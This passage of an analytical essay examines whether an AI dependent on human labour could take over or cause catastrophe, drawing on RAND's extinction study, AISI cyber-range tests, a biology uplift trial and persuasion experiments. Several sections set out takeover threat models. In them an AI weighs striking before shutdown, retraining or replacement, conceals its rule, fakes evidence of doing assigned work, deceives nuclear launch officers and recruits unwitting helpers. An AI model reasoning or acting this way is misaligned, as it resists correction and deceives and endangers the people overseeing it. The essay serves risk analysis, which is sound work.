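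Some harm can happen without an AI weighing its own prospects. For example, a fault in the software that balances a power grid could black out a country. An AI whose goals end with its current task could also do a lot of damage, because it has no reason to care whether it will have electricity next month.

An AI could also have long-term goals and misjudge its position. A commenter on the second copy of the post compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The commenter imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The successor plays the evil AI without thinking it through, and takes control of much of the world's computers, communications and power by hacking or persuasion. Much later it needs a repair and tries to call the maintenance staff, but nobody answers and the phones don't work. The commenter was looking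 for the greatest harm the weakest system could do, and suspected that AI might become capable of such a disaster before it was clever enough to avoid hurting itself.

People who use AI to do harm also depend on farms and power stations, but people have started wars and planted bombs despite that dependence.

### When waiting stops being worth it

AI Impacts compares killing everyone now with surviving, but a dependent AI that waits might not survive either. Its developers could shut it down, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. A small example shows how this affects the choice. *All the numbers in it are invented.*

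Suppose that an AI attacking today would have a 50% chance of winning and, if it won, a 10% chance of keeping its machines running without people. Its chance of lasting success is

0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

Suppose also that in ten years the AI could do without people, and that an attack would then be certain to work. If its chance of being shut down, retrained or replaced is *p* each year, its chance of avoiding all three for ten years is (1 − p)¹⁰.

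| Yearly chance of removal | Chance of lasting ten years | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | wait |
| 10% | 35% | wait |
| 26% | 5% | about equal |
| 50% | 0.1% | strike now |

The AI would attack now rather than wait if the yearly risk were above about 26%. If it didn't depend on people, an immediate attack would succeed half the time, and the threshold would be about 7%. So in this example, dependence makes the AI tolerate nearly four times the yearly risk before it attacks. If self-sufficiency were only three years away, it would tolerate 63%. This kind of AI tolerates more yearly risk as it gets closer to self-sufficiency, so its good behaviour would be most reliable shortly before it no longer needed people and attacked.

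A removal rate of 26% is not high for an industry that replaces its leading models about once a year. But replacement is a loss to the AI only if its successor has different aims. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a system whose goal is a meaningless by-product of training. Further training might change that goal, or the system might never get another chance to act. If it understands this, it may try to seize power early, so takeover attempts could come from less capable AIs than people expect. Such attempts would be easier to defeat, though a failed attempt can still kill many people.

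An early AI also has reasons not to attempt a takeover. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, points out that the prospect of failure makes an attempt less attractive, especially to an AI with other priorities. It also distinguishes escape from takeover, since escape could be easy even if takeover remains very difficult. An AI that would be satisfied with running unnoticed on somebody's servers has no need to take over, and it has good reason to want the electricity to stay on.

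The example also leaves out the option of never striking. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) includes it by giving the AI a reward *r* at every step for as long as it runs. Under human control there is a fixed chance *p* of shutdown per step, and after a successful takeover there is none. If the AI values each step at γ times the one before, the two futures are worth

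r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p)) under control, and r ÷ (1 − γ) after a takeover.

If a failed attack gains the AI nothing, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of lasting success is greater than the value of continuing under the risk of shutdown divided by the value of running without that risk. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, a far-sighted AI (γ = 0.99) needs a chance of about 50%, while a short-sighted one (γ = 0.5) needs 99%. This is a problem for AI Impacts' argument, which requires an AI that cares about the distant future, because that kind of AI also has the most to gain from getting rid of the off switch. Dependence still matters a great deal, because the chance of lasting success may be far below 50% if nobody is left to repair the machines.

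People can make waiting more or less attractive to an AI. Threatening to shut it down more often makes waiting less attractive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the possible result as a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects them to shut it down. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* instead suggests offering deals to early misaligned AIs, in the hope that this could help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous systems built later. An AI would have to believe that people would keep their word, which may be the hardest part.

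### Rulers who depend on the people they rule

An AI might depend on people and still rule them, as governments have always done with those who grow the food and pay the taxes.

In medieval Egypt, for example, the Ayyubid sultans bought boys, mostly Turkic, in foreign slave markets and trained them as an elite army, the mamluks. They expected slaves with no relatives in Egypt to be loyal only to the sultan. In 1250, during a war against French crusaders, a new sultan threatened to purge the senior mamluks. They had little to gain by waiting, so they killed him. The mamluks then took over the state and held it until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

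The mamluks always depended on other people. Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, describes how taxes on farmland paid for the army. A commander lived on the revenue of one to ten villages, usually from a house in Cairo. If the mamluks had lived scattered on country estates, they would probably have faced rebellion, but as a group they could put rebellions down. They also kept the population divided by tying people to separate patrons. Resistance was mostly occasional mob violence, such as attacks on the warehouses where landholders stored their crops, which served to signal discontent or win a settlement.

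The mamluks' dependence on farmland helped to bring them down, but peasants withholding their labour had little to do with it. A mamluk's sons could not inherit his rank or land, so influential mamluks moved state land into religious endowments that would support their children. This shrank the tax base and, in Blaydes's account, left the sultanate open to invasion after more than two and a half centuries.

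The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The mamluks carried their own weapons, whereas an AI without robots would need human police and soldiers, any of whom might refuse, although an officer who sees an arrest warrant on a screen usually makes the arrest. Egyptian peasants had to farm to eat, but a data centre technician can quit without going hungry that week. The mamluks had to control one fertile river valley, while AI depends on specialists in many countries under rival governments. Other differences favour the AI, since copies of one model might cooperate better than the mamluks, who were intense rivals, and wouldn't have sons to provide for. The case was also chosen because the coup succeeded. Muslim states had used slave armies since the ninth century, and a single coup can't show how often such armies turned on their owners.

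The Mamluk Sultanate shows that a dependent group can rule for a long time, which refutes the claim that dependence makes takeover impossible. It is much weaker evidence about how likely an AI would be to take over.

### Turchin's three steps

Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, describes a scenario in which an AI takes over a country, builds an industry that runs without people, and only then kills everyone. He leaves out superintelligence and nanotechnology because many people find both improbable.

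As a first step, the AI might take over a country by advising a puppet who wins an election, controlling its electronic government or staging a coup. Turchin expects nobody to welcome an AI ruler, so it would keep its rule secret. He doubts that any military would put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, but an AI that already ran the country would control them anyway. It would struggle to take over every country at once, because a method that works in a dictatorship may not work in a democracy. Other AIs might take over some countries in the meantime.

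In the second step, robots build more robots, including humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. Turchin thinks that chip plants are the main difficulty and that the step might take about a year. The last step is a combined biological, nuclear and drone attack on the rest of the world.

Turchin recognises that the second step is the weak one. Other countries could see the construction and bomb it. He suggests building underground, but he also says that the robot industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and hiding that would be very hard. His one-year estimate also looks far too short. Even at Davidson and Hadshar's optimistic rate of growth, an AI that started with 100,000 robots would have only about 200,000 after a year.

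A reader of the scenario questioned the need for secrecy. If an AI could design a data centre that robots maintain, companies would gladly buy it and help with any parts the AI couldn't yet handle. The robot sector would outgrow the human one and start to outbid it for land, security and political influence. The factories would belong to legitimate companies whose customers want them to stay open, so there would be no hidden industry to bomb.

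### Handing over production willingly

Like AI Impacts, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that dependence protects people, but they apply the point to institutions and don't assume a hostile AI. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the same need pushed them towards mass education and wider political rights. Even a dictatorship needs some cooperation from its population. If AI could do the work and generate the tax revenue, people would remove much of that pressure themselves by replacing workers with AI.

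Competition would push firms to replace people with AI. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that let AI decide. Firms and workers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages and other payments for labour make up around 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. People who lost their wages would also lose much of their influence over what companies produce, unless governments redistributed income on a scale never seen before.

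In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction without any AI planning an attack, in which case the comparison between striking and waiting would be irrelevant.

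AI can keep depending on some people long after it has stopped depending on most. Lee expects businesses to keep a few people for awkward tasks. Those few would have some bargaining power, but everyone else would have lost theirs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe a society that moves towards disaster without resisting. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as political movements, organised resistance and open conflict. Drawing on the history of warfare, he argues that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them. He also expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

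This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which today's trends lead smoothly to human irrelevance. It is less damaging to the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, because they ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies growing rich from AI would use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a struggle but doesn't establish who would win it. That would depend heavily on timing, because workers can win a strike only while someone still needs their work.

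## Which catastrophes can be caused without owning any industry?

An AI with no industry of its own could in principle cause an enormous catastrophe using things people have already built, such as laboratories, power grids and nuclear weapons. Killing everyone would be much harder. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND looked for a way an AI could do it, and their findings are also useful for thinking about smaller disasters.

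### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. One convincing scenario would refute this, so they looked for one. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as success. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often call existential threats.

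The RAND team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which nine countries own more than 12,000. Even if the warheads were aimed at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few of them to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agrees in The Debrief that today's weapons probably couldn't cause extinction, but he thinks a country that really wanted to could build an arsenal that plausibly would. The finding therefore depends on the size of the current stockpile.

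Disease came closer to being an extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than that, a disease would have to spare no more than about one person in two million. Vermeer and his colleagues judged that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means. According to the full report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

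Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, because people could move as far as the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange this production and hide it from international monitors. The full report calls the scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

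An attacker might also combine methods. The report suggests that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where the survivors lived. Even a viable population of survivors could die out in the next natural disaster, because a small, impoverished population is much more vulnerable.

Vermeer's summary is that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction. That is a reasonable reading, although the team set out to test a stronger claim and nearly refuted it. Their confidence about nuclear weapons comes from physical quantities such as ash and farmland. Their doubts about the other two threats mostly concern whether an AI could organise and conceal a huge operation, which is much harder to calculate. The three researchers also can't rule out threats they haven't thought of.

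### The four capabilities

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

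The fourth is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, though an AI that only wanted to kill the remaining survivors would not need indefinite growth. The team included it because an AI would have to keep hunting survivors after the societies that maintained it had collapsed. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, presents the reasoning of a sceptic who relies on the same point and expects AI to become superintelligent before it can survive alone.

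The requirement that the AI be able to survive without people fits the disease scenario well but the gas scenario poorly. The Sociable says that, at minimum, the gas scenario requires an AI to want extinction, organise the manufacturing and hide what it was doing. It doesn't list survival without people. If the AI managed to release enough gas, the planet would keep heating for centuries even if no computer was still running. So on RAND's figures, an AI indifferent to its own survival might not need the fourth capability for this route. It would still depend on the chemical industry and its workers until all the gas had been made.

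Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, since that would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. He would instead reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics more closely and invest in AI safety research, all of which would be worth doing for other reasons.

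### Would lasting control be enough?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a reply the following month. Its main objection is that those who seize power rarely do so by killing all their subjects. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. If an AI could gain lasting control over humanity by killing a similar share of people, it could later cause extinction by any method and at any speed it chose. RAND would then have measured the wrong thing, because taking control requires far less killing than extinction does.

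The Dutch surrendered to much more force than the bombing of Rotterdam. The German army had already overrun much of the country and was threatening to bomb a second city. An AI without soldiers or robots would need people to supply that kind of force. The occupation also lasted only five years, because armies elsewhere kept fighting. To make its control permanent, an AI would have to leave no one outside its control who could fight to end it.

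One reader of the reply objected that loss of control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone. The reader also said the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of causing extinction and hadn't tried to reassure anyone about nuclear war. The answer was that a ruler can order one part of the population to kill another, or get a small group to build a weapon on a false pretext. Past genocides needed little technology, and an AI whose rule was secure would be in no hurry.

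The Observatory did change the question, as the reader says, but the new question is at least as important. The Observatory's route doesn't remove the need for the fourth capability, because an AI could rule people and still depend on them, as the mamluks did. But once in power, it would have the time and the workforce to build machines that could replace them. It could therefore acquire the fourth capability after taking power, whereas RAND required it to have that capability before the killing was over.

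The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to three methods. A reader replied that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that the natural first step was to name one RAND had missed. That request seems fair, because the argument that a superintelligence would think of something can't be refuted and so gives a doubter very little to assess.

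The two sides disagree about the labour an AI would need to cause a catastrophe with disease. RAND assumed it would need human help or generally capable robots, while the Observatory thinks it could simply hire people or otherwise convince them to help. Another reader suspected that drones are already good enough for part of the work.

### When the question is catastrophe

One commenter suggested asking sceptics roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. This is a better question than whether AI could kill everyone, because a person who answers "zero" has to defend that, and any other answer leads to a discussion of how the AI would do it. By RAND's standard, a plague that killed all but 800,000 of the eight billion people now living would be a failed attempt at extinction.

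An AI does not need the fourth capability to cause a catastrophe short of extinction. If it sets off a war or an epidemic, it has to keep working only until the damage can continue by itself. It does not need the first capability either. Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but lesser disasters can, and a human user can supply the intent to do harm. The AI would still have to affect some physical system, and it might have to deceive people, though for much less time than it would take to hunt down the last survivors.

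| Route | Physical assets needed | Who owns them | Must the AI survive afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on essential services | Power, water, hospital or communications systems, and computers to attack them from | Utilities, public bodies and private firms | No, but it may have to keep running while defenders try to restore service |
| Pathogen | A laboratory, its supplies, and people or robots to do the work | Universities, companies and states | Not for a pandemic. For extinction, RAND says yes |
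| Nuclear escalation | Warheads, delivery systems and early-warning systems | Nine states | No |
| Financial disruption | Exchanges, payment systems and trading accounts | Banks, investors, exchange operators and central banks | No |

An AI that used any of these routes would be using somebody else's property, and it might not even need direct access to the most dangerous part. RAND considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately put AI into the chain of decisions, an AI might break into poorly protected systems, or an AI might deceive the people authorised to launch, either with political messages that make an attack seem necessary or with false technical data. In the third case, human officers would fire the weapons themselves through the proper channels, so a rule that kept AI out of the launch system would not prevent the attack.

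AI could raise the danger of war without deceiving anybody. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how an AI arms race between two nuclear states could turn military and make a first strike more likely. A state that got better at protecting its own secrets, or at reading its rival's, might also be more tempted to strike. This scenario doesn't require any AI system to escape or disobey, so it is better evidence about the dangers of AI in general than about an AI that has escaped its constraints.

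Cyberattacks have a longer record, and so far a much milder one. In 2015 a Russian military unit hacked the Ukrainian power grid and cut off more than 200,000 people for several hours. In late 2026 an AI-assisted attack hit the British department that pays state benefits. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says that on the fifth day millions of claimants still couldn't use many of its online services, and the government had not said who was responsible. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission. These incidents caused hardship, but an attack would have to keep a large region without power or water for weeks to resemble a catastrophe. The worse danger may be that a country retaliates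 against the wrong state because nobody can tell who damaged its infrastructure.

Financial disruption is probably the weakest of the four routes on its own, though it needs no factories. In 2012 faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, without any intelligence or malice. But financial damage is easier to contain or reverse than an epidemic, because exchanges can halt trading and cancel some trades, and governments can guarantee deposits. A long failure of the payment system would be more serious, because shops and hospitals would struggle to buy supplies.

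The case for the biological route is simpler. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens, and argues that AI could increase that number by reducing the expertise required. It also notes that Covid-19 quarantines caused a global recession and still didn't prevent millions of deaths. One of the optimists in *Why They Disagree* argues instead that language models add nothing meaningful to ordinary sources of information and can't supply practical expertise, and that even capable groups avoid biological weapons because of international bans and because they can't protect themselves. The last reason is weaker for an AI than for a human attacker because an AI can't catch a disease, but its human helpers can, and they might refuse for that reason.

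Researchers have now measured parts of the cyber and biological routes directly.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well a model can attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take human experts about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model completed 16.

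A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. This test is the most relevant to physical harm, because such systems run real machinery. Mythos Preview failed it in April, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computing before it reached the industrial part. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but they show that the newer version can complete a task that the model had failed completely a few weeks earlier.

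Both ranges were easier than a well-defended network. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that it could not tell from its evidence how models would perform against defended systems.

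So AISI built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI put no deliberate weaknesses in it. The task was to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI took five months to build the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

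Two models succeeded, and AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish (an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Given 12 successes in 12 runs, it is fairly safe to say that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is above about 78%.

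The attacks were also cheap. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The five-hour figure in several headlines is for the fastest run, which cost about $50.

This does not prove that the models could break into a real company of the same kind. A mistake in the network's setup let them reach internal systems that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had meant to protect, so they effectively started inside, though without any passwords. No human or AI security team was watching. AISI had switched off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards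 against helping with cyberattacks (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

The test may also understate what these models could do to real companies, which have careless staff and forgotten old machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI regards its results as a minimum, since a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve on them. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, says the test is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. He also expects models with similar abilities and freely downloadable weights to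 appear during 2027. Anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards.

The private evaluator Irregular found clearer limits in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested models on challenges involving real software and hardware, sorted by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest class.

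None of these tests measured any damage, let alone a catastrophe. An attacker with administrative control of a company's computers could steal its research or wipe its files, but causing deaths would take much more, such as finding a network that controls dangerous machinery and keeping its operators from stepping in. Cooling Tower tests some of these further steps. Zero Energy shows that an AI can work out an unfamiliar attack for itself, so it is unwise to assume a system is safe just because nobody has published a way to break into it. There is separate evidence on what AI agents have done on real networks.

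### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best experiment on the biological route, however, found that a language model gave novices no statistically significant advantage on the main measure, which was completing the core of a series of laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues published this randomised trial in February 2026. The 153 participants had either a model's help or the internet alone. About 5% of those with a model completed the core of the series, compared with nearly 7% of those without one.

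This is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist, but weaker evidence that it gave no help. Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if the model at least tripled the completion rate. People with a model also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was significant either.

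Other testing by AISI gave a more worrying impression. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a late 2025 announcement of the institute's findings, says that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Both findings can be true, since a novice might get through one unfamiliar procedure with help and still fail at a whole sequence of them. A randomised comparison is stronger evidence because it shows what similar people can do without AI.

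No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with the much more capable models of 2026. Negative results can go out of date quickly: GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded consistently. However, cyberattacks take place entirely on computers, and laboratory work doesn't. More importantly, the trial tested beginners, so it can't show how much a model would help someone with years of training. Nor can it show what a model could do by directing an automated laboratory, the possibility that worries Noah Smith. If 30,000 people can already do the work, an AI that found one willing expert among them wouldn't need to teach a novice.

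## Could an AI get people to do its physical work?

An AI that can't do lab work itself would need a person to do it. It could pay, deceive, persuade or threaten someone, or look for somebody who already wanted to help. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could recruit people in most of these ways. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that an AI with an internet connection can do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. In their view, people who picture an AI as unable to affect the outside world haven't imagined what they would do in its place.

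People who run businesses in cities they have never visited can rely on a legal identity, a bank account and courts that enforce contracts. An escaped AI would have to fake these or borrow them from a person, so it might need one human helper before it could hire any others.

### A workforce of copies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat them if there were enough copies. He asks readers to suppose that AIs around the world, each able to do roughly what a skilled person could do remotely, have decided to cooperate against humanity. He leaves their reasons for other essays.

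To estimate how many there might be, he takes figures from a report by Cotra on the computing that such a system would need. He assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing that went into training could therefore run copies for a total of

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, which is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more machines and find ways to fit more copies onto each machine, so their number could reach billions.

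The estimate holds up fairly well if the inputs change. Cotra's central figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is ten times Karnofsky's, which would still leave about 30 million copies. However, only the owner of the machines could run that many. A single escaped copy would start with whatever it could rent or steal. A modern AI processor can in theory do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so on Karnofsky's figures a thousand rented processors could run at most 10,000 copies. That would be about as much skilled labour as a large company has, but far less than a rival civilisation would have.

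In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, companies run huge numbers of AIs, which mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Before they act, they need somewhere to run that people can't switch off, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could buy the property and rent the servers. The authorities would have trouble recognising the danger because it would all officially belong to people. Or the AIs could use a company's servers for their own plans and fake evidence that they were doing its work.

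If people run only a few AIs, one might break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit some helpers and start earning money. From outside, it could look like a group of people renting computers for a trading business. Karnofsky calls all of this speculative. He compares the AIs to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that frightening, though people on Earth might be able to unplug an AI and could not unplug the aliens.

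### Hiring people

AI agents can already hire people for physical jobs on RentAHuman, a website that two founders launched in February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) lists dog-walking, deliveries, checking things in person and describing how food tastes. Hundreds of thousands of people joined within about five weeks of the launch.

RentAHuman seems to have had far more workers than work. A reporter who tried the site soon after its launch earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). One person's two days don't show much about the market, and the company has since found some customers. In its profile at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, RentAHuman claims to be running live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat. Many people are evidently willing to take small, lawful jobs from software,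 so an AI with money could probably get a parcel collected or a machine plugged in.

Paying people would leave an AI vulnerable, because banks keep records and governments can freeze accounts. This would hurt an AI more than a human boss whose followers might work unpaid. One reader of Lee's newsletter Understanding AI thought a ban on AIs spending money wouldn't last, because businesses would gain too much from letting them.

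### Helpers who don't know what they are doing

An AI could also give people harmless-looking instructions that added up to something harmful. Another of Lee's readers suggested that an AI in control of an Amazon warehouse could send any product anywhere, because the staff pick and pack what the system tells them to. It could then use faked phone calls to persuade gullible customers to assemble the parts into drones. An AI that took over Google Maps could steer thousands of drivers into a traffic jam. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how traffic jams and consumer drones would lead to taking over the world. The reader answered that an AI that pushed countries closer to nuclear war as a side effect would be bad enough. That seems a fair answer if the question is about catastrophe, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI could take over.

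AI systems have already drawn crowds on a small scale. Yudkowsky and Soares mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The people who went to the parade risked only an evening, so it is weak evidence about what else people would do because a computer told them to.

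A stronger example, which involves no AI, is the 2017 killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. Two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video show. If so, strangers can carry out the last step of a murder without knowing it. But others made and delivered the poison, and they could hardly have thought it was a prank.

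### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments now show that AIs can influence people in text conversations, although sceptics have asked how they would acquire the social skills to do so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, giving them little more than instructions to persuade with information.

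The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. Software assigned their partners at random, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were chatting with an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except the random members of the public, who could earn only a small bonus.

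| Persuaders | Number of people | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still did better by about four points. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

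The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. An AI posing as a human friend would also have to write at human length and speed, but it would still be as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants were very poor at noticing which claims were false.

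The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments in which AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Information explained the changes in people's opinions, but there was no evidence that it explained their actions. It would therefore be risky to predict what an AI can get people to do from how much it changes their opinions.

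The effects faded too. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. Fading would be a problem for a plot that lasted a year, though not for one that only needed somebody to post a package. Repeated conversations might keep the effect alive, but nobody has tested this.

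Persuading people in these studies is very different from recruiting someone for a crime. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to their partner for ten or fifteen minutes and risked at most a pound they had just received. Someone who agrees to grow a virus for an AI risks prison or death, and can first ask a friend whether the request sounds right. We can't estimate how many people would agree from a 13-point shift in average opinion on a policy.

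However, an AI recruiter doesn't need to persuade the average person. With thousands of copies, it could hold many conversations at once and look for the one person in a million who would say yes. The experiments don't measure how many such people there are or how easily an AI could find them.

### Threats and willing allies

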